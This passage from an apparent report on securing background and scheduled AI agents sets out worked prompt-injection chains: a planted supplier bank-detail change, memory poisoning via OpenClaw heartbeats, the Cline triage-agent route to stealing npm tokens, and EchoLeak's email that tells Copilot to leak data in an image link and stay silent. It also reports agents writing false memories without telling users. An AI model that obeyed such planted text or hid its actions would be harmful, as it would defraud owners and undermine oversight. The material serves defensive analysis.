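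Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test would not depend on a model's ability to resist attacks. In the four areas of AgentDojo, a common set of security tests, 75% to 100% of attempts to steal data succeeded without the system and none succeeded with it. Checking each call against the declared task reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%.

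The checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle machine, but they made the agents less successful at their legitimate tasks. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. An owner might accept that drop for payments but would probably find it irritating for filing.

Someone also has to write down the permissions, the prohibited combinations and the purpose of the job before the agent starts. That is a lot of work for a quick request, but more reasonable for a nightly job, where the owner can do it once and reuse it. Muruaga's proof that the system blocks prohibited combinations holds only if the list of those combinations is complete. The system doesn't check the details of every call, so it could allow a payment of $9,000 to the right supplier when the bill was for $900.

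Checks that cover only one session can also miss a leak spread across a scheduled agent's runs. Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't act across sessions, and when a task ends, SARA clears its record of where actions came from. If each nightly run counts as a new session, an assistant could copy a confidential figure into its notes on Monday and email those notes to an outsider on Tuesday. Neither run would contain both steps. To catch the leak, the software would have to keep the history of the notes for as long as the assistant keeps the notes.

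## Scheduled runs that read untrusted content

The nightly invoice assistant opens whatever has arrived since the owner last looked, and anyone who knows the firm's email address can write to it. If an email contains a planted instruction or a false claim, the assistant may act on it that night, or save it in the notes it keeps between runs and act on it days later.

### How prompt injection works

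To carry out a prompt injection, an outsider doesn't need a password or access to the agent and needs only to place text where the agent will read it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, has 181 prompt injection tasks. In each, the user makes a harmless request, and the unsafe instruction is in material that the agent has to process to fulfill it. That material can be an email, a web page, a document, a chat message, a calendar entry, a payment screen or a social media post.

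With the invoice assistant, an attack could go like this:

1. The owner asks the assistant to file the week's invoices.
2. The model calls the email tool, and the software returns the text of an email that appears to come from a supplier.
3. Under the invoice details, the email says that the supplier's bank account has changed and that the payment list needs updating before anyone can file the invoice.
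4. The model receives this text in the same input as the owner's request and treats the update as part of the job.
5. The model proposes the update as an ordinary tool call, and the software runs it with the owner's credentials.

Like the instruction in step 3, some of *AgentCanary*'s planted instructions are presented as tasks the agent must complete before it can do what the user wants.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains the weakness by comparing agents with operating systems. In an operating system, trusted code determines what runs next, and a failed program returns an error code. In an agent, the model chooses the next step based on all the text in its input, and even a failed call returns ordinary language. Anyone who controls part of that text can therefore influence what the agent does.

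Developers can put a warning around outside content, but the warning is only text, and the model may disregard it. OpenClaw, the personal agent with the half-hourly heartbeat, adds such warnings. According to *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), they reach the model, but no later check in the software uses them. If the model makes a tool call despite a warning, the software handles the call like any other.

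### What a background run changes

A *foreground* run answers a user's message where the user can see it. A *background* run happens without a message from the user and may show the user nothing. Prompt injection works in both, but a user who asks for an inbox summary at least knows that the answer depends on the inbox, and may notice a strange email in the summary and tell the assistant to ignore it. In a background run, the assistant reads emails the user never asked about, and the user may not see the result.

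The assistant may also save what it reads and use it later. Suppose it reads the false bank details during a scheduled run on Monday night and saves them in its notes. On Friday the owner types "pay invoice 1182", and the assistant sends the money to the new account. The payment is user-initiated, and the log shows an explicit command from the owner, but the mistake happened in Monday's scheduled run.

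*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, says more generally that once an agent saves untrusted content to memory, an attack on a single run can affect many later ones.

### OpenClaw's shared session

OpenClaw's design in January 2026 combined all of these problems. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), documentation dated 16 January, describes a heartbeat that ran in the agent's main *session*, the running conversation that the software sends to the model each time. By default, it worked as follows:

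1. At each heartbeat, the software sent the model a fixed message in the place where a user's message would go. It told the agent to follow the user's checklist and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention.
2. The agent worked through the checklist, which might include reading new emails or posts.
3. Everything from this run joined the same session as the user's own conversation.
4. If the reply began or ended with HEARTBEAT_OK and contained no more than 300 other characters, the software discarded it.

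A sentence like "I saved the supplier's new bank details" fits easily within the 300 characters, so the software could have thrown away the agent's only mention of the change.

When the user next asked a question, the model received both the earlier conversation and what it had read during the heartbeat. This continued until the session reset, for instance at the end of the day. The agent could also write to long-term memory files, either at the user's request or without being asked, and the software loaded these files into later sessions. Depending on the settings, the software also prompted the agent to save anything important before compressing older messages.

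Sharing a session gives a heartbeat access to the conversation, so it can follow up on something the user mentioned that morning, and the user can reply to an alert without explaining the background. Hiding the quiet replies spares the user pointless messages.

### Misinformation without hidden commands

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *OverAct*, tested how ordinary false information affects agents with this design. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had OpenClaw agents browse it during heartbeats. The manipulated posts recommended a software version with a known security flaw, praised the riskier of two invented financial services, or cited an academic paper that doesn't exist. None of the posts contained instructions to the agent.

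The researchers then gave each agent a related job, such as recommending which version of the software to install. They tested nine cases on five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Another copy of Haiku judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The three peak rates in their March 2026 paper measure different things:

| Peak rate | What it measures | When it occurred |
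|---|---|---|
| 61% | Answers that repeated the false claim in the same session, right after the heartbeat | The agent had a "bold" personality, a moderator wrote the post, and every comment agreed with it |
| 91% | Runs in which the false claim entered long-term memory | The user asked the agent to review the whole session and save useful findings |
| 76% | Runs in which the false claim affected an answer in a new session | The user made the same request, and the agent had no web search |

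Under the conditions that produced the 61%, the five agents were misled about 47% of the time on average, and an agent told to be skeptical was misled only 17% of the time. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status. This is bad news because opening several accounts and having them agree with each other is easier than becoming a moderator.

Web search was an unreliable defense in the same session because the agents could choose not to use it, or use it and still trust the post. With search available, the bold agent's error rate on the financial questions rose from 67% to 92%. That is a difference of only three answers out of 12, and no search could have settled a question about services the researchers had made up.

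The 91% figure depends heavily on what the user asks the agent to save. When the user didn't ask it to save anything, the agent saved no false claims to long-term memory, and none affected an answer in a new session. When the user casually said "jot down anything interesting from today," the agent saved the false claim in 27% of runs. The user presumably meant their own conversation, but the session also contained what the agent had read during the heartbeat.

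The attack was much weaker with a realistic feed. When only one post in 20 was false, the strongest request got the agent to save the claim in 29% of runs, and the claim affected later answers in 18%, or 11% with web search. These figures are a better guide than the peaks to what an owner can expect in an ordinary week, though 18% would still be high if the answer concerned a bank account.

The study didn't include the same test with a user asking the agent to browse the posts, so its results can't show that agents are more easily misled in the background. A false post might mislead an agent just as easily in the foreground, but the user would know that the agent had been reading the forum and could ask where a recommendation came from.

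### The February fix

Zhang and colleagues tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. On 16 February, issue 17804 in the project's tracker proposed removing quiet heartbeats from the session. The project did this on 17 February in *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns* (OpenClaw, 2026). With this change, the software records the length of the session's transcript before each heartbeat and cuts the transcript back to that length if nothing needs attention.

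This should stop a heartbeat that raises no alert from influencing the next answer through the transcript. But if the agent raises an alert about anything, the whole run stays in the session, including any false post it read. Cutting the transcript also doesn't remove a note that the agent has already written to a memory file. The researchers didn't repeat their tests after the fix, so their percentages apply only to the January version.

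The description of the fix calls quiet heartbeats "zero-information exchanges". That fits the reply, but the agent may have read 20 posts before giving it. Deleting the exchange also deletes the record of what the agent read, which an owner would need to trace a false memory. OpenClaw may have changed this since, because its current documentation says the transcript can still contain such exchanges for auditing.

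### The same attack in the foreground and the background

In July, the same team published a direct comparison of foreground and background runs, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a true prompt injection in one email among harmless ones. In the foreground runs a user asked the agent to check and summarize the inbox, while in the background runs the scheduler started the agent. The researchers later asked a related question in a new session.

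An attack succeeded from end to end only if the agent wrote the false memory, nothing in its visible reply gave this away, and the memory affected the later answer. These are the results for 56 test cases:

| Model | False memory written | Nothing in the reply gave the attack away | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% / 94.6% | 100% / 82.1% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% / 51.8% | 73.2% / 51.8% | 71.4% / 48.2% |
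| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% / 92.9% | 94.6% / 80.4% | 80.4% / 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% / 98.2% | 94.6% / 21.4% | 78.6% / 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% / 89.3% | 100% / 96.4% | 91.1% / 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% / 96.4% | 87.5% / 51.8% | 75.0% / 42.9% |

The full attack succeeded more often in the background for all six models. For Sonnet 4.5 the difference was only five cases out of 56, which could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain a difference in the same direction for all six.

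For most of the models, how the run started made little difference to whether the agent wrote the false memory. Averaged over all six, that rate fell only from 92% in background runs to 87% in foreground runs, while the success rate of the whole attack fell from 81% to 56%. Most of the drop in the attack's success therefore came from the agents' replies, which in foreground runs more often showed the user what had happened.

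MiniMax-M2.5 is the extreme case, writing the false memory in almost every foreground run. But it also tended to include its internal working in its replies, where a user could read about the change. Zhang and colleagues point out that better-behaved models give tidier answers, which make an attack harder to notice.

Sonnet 4.6 is an exception because it wrote far fewer false memories in the foreground. In both modes, it wrote the memory as often as it gave a reply that revealed nothing. This suggests that it usually either wrote the memory without telling the user or rejected the email and told the user. The experiment doesn't show why it rejected more emails in the foreground. It may have examined them more closely because it had to summarize each one for someone. Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote somewhat fewer false memories in the foreground, but its replies explain little of the gap.

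The gap also depends on the agent software. When two other personal agents ran GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 82.1% of background cases and 51.8% of foreground cases for Hermes, compared with 80.4% and 78.6% for NanoClaw. Having a user present helped very little with NanoClaw because its foreground replies rarely showed signs of the attack.

These success rates would probably be much lower for an ordinary scam email. The researchers optimized their emails for the attack, and five simpler kinds of attack never got GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 to write a false memory. Sonnet 4.6 exposed all of those simpler attacks in its replies, even when it ran in the background, so an owner can still learn of an attack from an unattended run.

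The choice of test cases also raises the rates. The researchers began with 200 false memories and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behavior when planted by hand. They drew the 56 test cases from those 108. They also assumed that the email had already got past any spam filter. These choices affect both modes, so they matter less for the comparison between modes than for the overall rates. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the two Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's developer kit instead of OpenClaw.

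No real users took part. An automated judge decided whether a reply revealed the attack, and a busy owner could miss a sentence that the judge caught. In that case, the true foreground rates would be closer to the background rates.

### Separate sessions

An obvious remedy is to run each heartbeat in its own session, an option OpenClaw added on 14 March 2026, according to its *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026). This also saves money, because companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that models process. A heartbeat that carries the full conversation uses about 100,000 tokens, while one in its own session uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 heartbeats a day, the total falls from about 4.8 million tokens to at most 240,000.

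A heartbeat that runs in a separate session lacks the context of the main conversation. If the owner mentions at 4 p.m. that they have paid a bill by phone, a separate heartbeat at 4:30 may still report the bill as overdue. This is probably why heartbeats still run in the main session by default, according to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Heartbeat*. Quiet replies are also still hidden by default. The software keeps some hidden results as context for the user's next message, so a heartbeat the user never saw can influence an answer.

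OpenClaw has also reduced the risk by giving the heartbeat fewer tasks. A user who wants regular inbox checks should now create a separate scheduled job for them.

Separate sessions do little to protect long-term memory. Hermes starts a new session for each scheduled job, but the July attack still succeeded there in 82.1% of background cases because all the sessions share the same memory. Moving the memory from files to the database Mem0 didn't help either. The attack then succeeded in 85.7% of background cases in both OpenClaw and Hermes.

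To close that route, the software could stop background runs from writing to memory, or hold each proposed note until the user approves it. The assistant would then be slower to learn about real changes. If a supplier moved to a new bank, for example, the assistant would keep the old details until the user approved the note, but the user should want that delay for bank details.

### Labels that show where a memory came from

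The software could instead let background runs save what they read but label each memory with its source. It could then require payments to be based on information from the owner, while allowing reminders based on unverified emails. As with the calendar agent's privacy rules, this works only if the labels are correct.

Labels that mark content as untrusted are easy to lose. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and writes a summary of it. The summary then looks like the agent's own note, with nothing linking it to the page. The proposed remedy is to label any note based on untrusted content as untrusted too. The same rule applies when a trusted tool repeats an outsider's text.

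The software also has to enforce the labels. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six models on 60 sessions of simulated office work, with 150 planted memories for each model. When the models could see the labels but the software didn't enforce them, the attacks' success rate fell to 0–1% for four models and stayed at 15% and 67% for the other two. An owner may not know which kind of model they have, and a product can switch models in an update.

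Labels also made the agents less useful. In the test without enforcement, models that respected the labels lost up to 30 percentage points, because the software sometimes merged trusted memories with untrusted ones. Suppose the assistant asks the owner whether a supplier has moved, and the owner says yes. If the software merges that answer with the supplier's email, the answer inherits the email's untrusted label and later expires.

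Labels also lead to more questions for the user. Models that followed the labels asked before acting, and when a model ignored them, the software asked instead. Either way, a run scheduled for 2 a.m. has to wait for the user to answer. Motwani used simple attack texts that didn't adapt to the defense, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

A softer approach is to rank memories by source, so that the agent uses untrusted ones less often without excluding them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a system that gave each memory up to 0.45 points for relevance to the question and subtracted 0.245 points if the memory was untrusted. To rank above a trusted memory, an untrusted one therefore needed a relevance score that was higher by more than half the maximum. A true email about a supplier's new address would often rank below an old note that merely mentioned the supplier.

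A smaller penalty would let more useful emails through, but it could also let through a false memory that an attacker has written to closely match the expected question. The study found no setting that blocked the attacks without excluding all untrusted content. This result applies to that way of adding up scores, and another formula might do better.

Filtering the content itself did worse. The same system's filter caught 83% of ordinary prompt injections but none of 360 poisoned memories, because the memories contained no suspicious commands. The false posts in the March experiment would be hard to filter for the same reason.

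### A digest of background work

Since much of the July gap came from what users could see, showing them more should help. In a further foreground test, the researchers added a request for the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken:

| Agent and model | Whole attack succeeded without the request | Whole attack succeeded with the request | False memory still written with the request |
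|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Developer kit, Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |
| Developer kit, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |

The request mostly made the attack visible. In OpenClaw, the agent still wrote the false memory in about two thirds of cases, so the user would have to notice the report and remove the memory. Nobody has tested this in background runs, where the user would also have to come back to read the report.

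The report also depends on the model to disclose what happened. With Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the replies revealed nothing even though the user had asked directly. OpenClaw's settings don't solve this. A user can choose to see the quiet replies, but a reply saying that nothing needed attention doesn't mention what the agent saved. OpenClaw used to have an option to send the agent's reasoning with its alerts, with a warning that this could reveal more than the user wanted. According to the current documentation, reasoning stays internal.

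It would be safer for ordinary software to write the digest by comparing the memory files before and after each run. The researchers made this comparison to score their attacks, so it is feasible. It shows every change, whether or not the model mentions it, but not which changes are false.

Few people would read 48 reports a day, and the reports don't help an owner who stops reading them. One digest each morning is more realistic, with changes to memory at the top and filed documents further down. If it includes the line "new bank details for a supplier, from an email at 1:40 a.m.", then before paying anything the owner can call the supplier on a number they already had.

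## Events that outsiders can set off

If the invoice assistant runs whenever an email arrives, a stranger can start it. Strangers can also start an agent that a public software project runs on every bug report or proposed code change, because anyone with an account can usually submit one.

### What a stranger gains

An outsider who can start the agent might choose the first night of a holiday, when the owner is unlikely to be watching. If the attempt fails, the outsider can try again without waiting for the next scheduled run.

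If a planted instruction works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker could send 100 emails to the nightly assistant, but would learn nothing from them until after 2 a.m. On a public software project, the agent often posts its reply publicly, so an attacker can reword a failed message and resubmit it within minutes.

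*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven kinds of attack on real automated GitHub workflows, running each one five times. The outcome never changed between runs, so an attacker probably gains more from rewording an attack than from repeating it. Agents from all four AI providers were vulnerable to at least one serious attack in the setups tested.

In the attacks that most worried Isbarov and colleagues, the outsider who triggers the agent also writes some of its instructions. Many coding agents begin by loading a file in which the project's owner explains how to work on the code. If the workflow downloads a proposed change before starting the agent, and the change includes a new version of that file, the agent treats the outsider's text as the owner's. Leading models increasingly resist instructions in the description of a change, according to the researchers,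 but instructions in this file appear to come from the owner.

Simulated tests can miss attacks like these. Fourteen attack routes worked on GitHub, but AgentDojo, the test set that Muruaga used, wrongly classed 10 of them as failures. It doesn't reproduce details of the real machine, such as where GitHub's software stores a login.

### The Cline case

Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs, used an agent running on Claude to give a first response to GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests. From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, anyone could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run any command on its temporary machine, and the software pasted the issue's title directly into its prompt. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how a stranger could have used the agent to take over Cline's releases.

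The agent couldn't change Cline's code, and it had no access to the tokens that Cline used to publish new versions. But there was an indirect route to those tokens, which in outline went like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a program.
2. The agent installs it, which lets the stranger run code on the machine.
3. That code replaces files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's automated jobs share.
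4. The job that builds a new release every night loads the altered files, which steal the publishing tokens.

The release job runs on a timer at about 2 a.m. UTC and doesn't use an AI agent. The stranger can't start it, but can start the triage agent at any hour and then wait for the release job to run. Khan tried the prompt injection on a copy of the project, and the agent installed the program every time.

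Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and followed up three times without a useful answer, then published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Outsiders had been able to trigger the agent for 50 days, and any token that had already leaked would still work until Cline revoked it.

Cline revoked most of its tokens that day, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which developers install software packages. Staff then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the page didn't display the exposed one. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working tokens. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

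At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent with the heartbeat. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared, based on the time given in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). The release still stayed up for about eight hours.

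People and automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity figures reported by The Hacker News (2026). That is about normal for the program, which one report in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says is usually downloaded around 90,000 times a week, or about 4,300 times in eight hours.

The harm was small, since OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package didn't start it. The official security advisory (OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, 2026) rates the severity as low. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objects that a breach of this kind is as serious as a breach can be. The low rating is fair for what the package did, but someone with the same token could have published a version that stole passwords from everyone who installed it.

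### How the token got out

Khan and Cline agree that the agent's setup made the theft possible, and there is good evidence that someone attempted it. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found an issue from 28 January, 12 days before Khan's disclosure, with a title copied from Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public copy of the project, where the attacker probably found them. The attacker closed the issue after five minutes, then opened and closed more test issues until 31 January.

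Khan also noticed that Cline's nightly release jobs had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. The failures are consistent with altered files in the cache.

The rest is inference, because nobody has published a record of the token leaving Cline's systems, or proof that the person who opened the issue also released the package. Bargury makes both connections with "high confidence". Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but does not say that this happened, and the advisory says only that the token was compromised.

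The Hacker News nonetheless presents the whole chain as fact, while the AI Incident Database says the attacker "reportedly" used it. The database's more careful wording is better supported. The hostile issues, the failed jobs and the anonymous email are consistent with this chain, but the token could have leaked in some other way.

### Open triggers in other projects

Other projects let strangers start an agent. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI components and judged that an outsider could exploit 496 of them (3.7%). In 86.5% of those, the attacker could put the malicious text in an ordinary issue. One of the workflows belonged to OpenAI's own Codex project.

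The researchers analyzed workflow files and didn't attack the projects, so some of the 496 may be harder to exploit in practice. But maintainers had accepted or fixed the problem in 24 of the 26 cases where they responded.

In 419 of the 496 workflows, the risk came at least partly from a later script that acted on the model's answer, for example by changing an issue's labels. A stranger can therefore act through a model even if it has no tools of its own. Scheduled workflows can be exposed too. Google's example workflow for sorting issues on a schedule put their titles and text into the agent's prompt, until Wang and colleagues reported the problem and Google fixed it. An attacker could have planted the text just as easily, but would have had to wait for the next run.

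Whether strangers can start a run often depends on the component a project happens to use. Of 1,033 ready-made components in the study, only 21 had a setting for who may start them. Two popular ones gave very different results:

| Component | Has a setting for who may start it? | Workflows using it | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *claude-code-action* | Yes | 5,212 | 13 |
| GitHub's *ai-inference* | No | 795 | 393 |

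This is an imperfect test of the setting, because people use the two components for different jobs, and several projects seem to have copied the same *ai-inference* template. The setting also helps only if a project keeps it strict. Cline used Anthropic's component but configured it to accept everyone. But projects rarely add a restriction of their own. Among 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach the model and influence an action, only 56 had a working restriction.

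### EchoLeak and the user's question

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files, had the strictest kind of trigger in 2025, since only employees could use it. Researchers at Aim Labs still found a way for an outsider to steal data through it, which they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack:

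1. The attacker emails an employee. The email reads like ordinary instructions to its recipient, which gets it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email because it seems relevant.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot includes an image in its answer, with private data in the image's web address.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the data to the attacker.

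The attacker couldn't choose when this would happen, so the test email covered several common workplace topics, such as taking leave, so that many different questions would bring it up.

"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to click anything in the email or the answer. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both recorded that it needed no user interaction. Yet the data left only after an employee asked Copilot something. The employee's question started the run, but the employee didn't know that a stranger's email would help shape the answer.

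Being at the keyboard didn't protect the employee either. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025. Unlike in the Cline case, there is no evidence that anyone used it against a real company.

A related attack that year, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find private information and send it to an outside website. The request to that website came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and their company's security software might have had no record of it.

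A rule about who may start a run would not have stopped either attack, because the users were allowed to start their runs. To stop such attacks, the software has to limit whose text the agent reads or what the agent can send out.

### GitHub's limits on triggers and writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product in public preview, has limits of both kinds. A project's maintainers describe a job in plain language and choose what starts it, and GitHub runs the job with an agent such as Copilot or Claude Code. GitHub's *Triggers* lists what can start a job, including a new issue, a proposed code change, a comment with a slash command, and a schedule.

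According to GitHub, a project can restrict who may start a workflow based on their role. Outsiders usually propose code changes from a *fork*, their own copy of the project. GitHub's *Fork Support* explains that changes from forks don't start a workflow by default, though a project can allow forks it trusts. On public projects, a filter also hides content from the agent unless it comes from an owner, member or collaborator.

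The agent has read-only permissions by default, and GitHub doesn't automatically give it the project's passwords and tokens. If the agent wants to post a comment or propose a code change, the process has several stages:

1. The agent writes its proposal to a file in a fixed format.
2. An automated check, if the project has it on, looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
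3. If the project requires it, a reviewer approves the proposal.
4. A separate job cleans up the text and carries out the action, using only the permissions it needs for that action.

A project can bypass this by giving the agent direct write permission. If Cline had used these measures, some would have stopped the attack and others would have made little difference:

| Measure | Effect on the Cline attack | What a public project gives up |
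|---|---|---|
| Only people with a role in the project can start the agent | The stranger's issue wouldn't have started it | Automatic help for newcomers |
| Changes from forks can't start the agent | None, because the attack used an issue | Automatic review of most outsiders' code |
| The agent can't read newcomers' content | Might have hidden the title, but not if the workflow pasted it into the prompt | Automatic sorting of newcomers' reports |
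| Read-only permissions | Little, because Cline's agent already couldn't change the code | Direct edits by the agent |
| A separate, checked step for writes | Little, because the damage came from a command the agent ran on its own machine | Some speed |
| A list of internet addresses the agent may contact | Might have blocked the stranger's program, depending on the list | Access to sites nobody thought to list |
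| No cache shared between untrusted runs and release jobs | The altered files wouldn't have reached the release job | Some speed in building releases |

Read-only access can protect less than people expect. Cline's agent could only read the code, and the publishing tokens were in a separate job, much as GitHub recommends. The separation failed because the two jobs shared a cache. GitHub warns projects not to share caches that untrusted runs can write to, but it is up to the people who set up the workflow to follow that advice.

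Blocking forks would stop an outsider from using a proposed change to give the agent new instructions, as in the *GitInject* attacks. The separate step for writes is more useful against the attacks Wang and colleagues found, since 391 of their 496 cases involved writing to GitHub.

Khan recommended removing the triage agent's ability to run commands and edit files, which would have stopped it from installing the program. Cline later stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so a thief can no longer keep one for weeks before using it. These two fixes were among the most useful for Cline, and neither involved changing the agent's triggers.

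GitHub also lets a project set a date after which a workflow stops running. With a seven-day limit, Cline's agent would have switched off on 28 December, a month before the hostile issue. But the maintainers might well have extended the limit, since the agent would have seemed to be working.

### What public projects lose

Cline built its agent to answer strangers. Restricting the agent to people with a role in the project would have protected it from strangers, but it would then have answered only the people who needed it least. GitHub recognizes this problem and tells projects to turn off the content filter for workflows that sort issues or detect spam. The projects that most need protection from strangers' text are therefore likely to run without it.

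A maintainer could also approve each run before it starts. Isbarov and colleagues note that refusing a run blocks every attack in their study but leaves the contributor without an automatic review. If the maintainer approves the run, the agent is as exposed as before. A maintainer would probably notice a request for a strange program in an issue title, but could easily miss a changed instruction file among 50 others.

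A project can also have the agent start only when a maintainer labels an issue. The maintainer still has to look at every issue, but only long enough to decide whether it seems genuine. The agent can then do the slower work of finding the relevant code.

It would be better to let anyone trigger an agent that gives strangers a first response, but to give that agent very little power. Wang and colleagues recommend making the model choose from a fixed list, such as a set of approved labels, and having ordinary software reject anything else. If the agent can't run commands or contact other websites, a stranger who fools it can only get an issue mislabeled, which a maintainer can correct in seconds.

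An open trigger can still cost money. GitHub's default limit on AI use is $10 per run, so someone who opened 100 issues could cost a project up to $1,000 unless it also limits the number of runs.

The owner of the invoice assistant could use the same arrangement. Any email could start a run that files documents, but the assistant would make payments only in a separate run that the owner starts. A stranger could then fill a folder with junk, but couldn't choose when the assistant pays a bill.

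## Checking a call before it runs

After the assistant proposes a payment, the software can stop it before any money moves. It can show the owner an approval prompt, or pass the call to an *action classifier*, a separate model that allows or blocks calls in a person's place. It can also run the call unchecked. Most of the evidence on these options comes from coding agents, whose users may see dozens of prompts a day.

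### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could mean most commands are safe, but people also tend to stop reading prompts when they see similar ones all day, which researchers call *approval fatigue*.

Users are much choosier about plans, rejecting 39% of those the model presents for approval. Part of the difference may be taste, since a programmer can reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Users also see more when they judge a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the typical prompt shows a command as a single raw line.

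A single line can hide a lot. Someone who approves *python3 setup.py* permits whatever that script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. (Some cases involved both.)

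Many people get rid of permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule lets an agent do almost anything without asking, because a Python program can delete files or send email.

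*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that a user's repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish the work. This is a problem for software that tries to learn from past approvals, because an owner who has approved 200 payments in a row hasn't necessarily agreed to the next one.

### A study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured approval fatigue directly in the study it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier. The published totals work out as follows:

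| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than using the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

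The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it made that product the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command would not have damaged anything of theirs. They knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and may have assumed that nothing in the test environment could do harm. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reaches 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

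People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day's worth of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. People asked to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of those that went too far.

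Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, which probably kept people alert. The tester study had one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to real use. The two studies suggest that an owner who gets three clearly written payment prompts a week may check them properly, but one who gets 50 a day probably won't.

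Sending people fewer prompts didn't help by itself. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled the safe actions and passed all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who still approved 46%. In a third group, participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses simulations to reach a related conclusion, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter.

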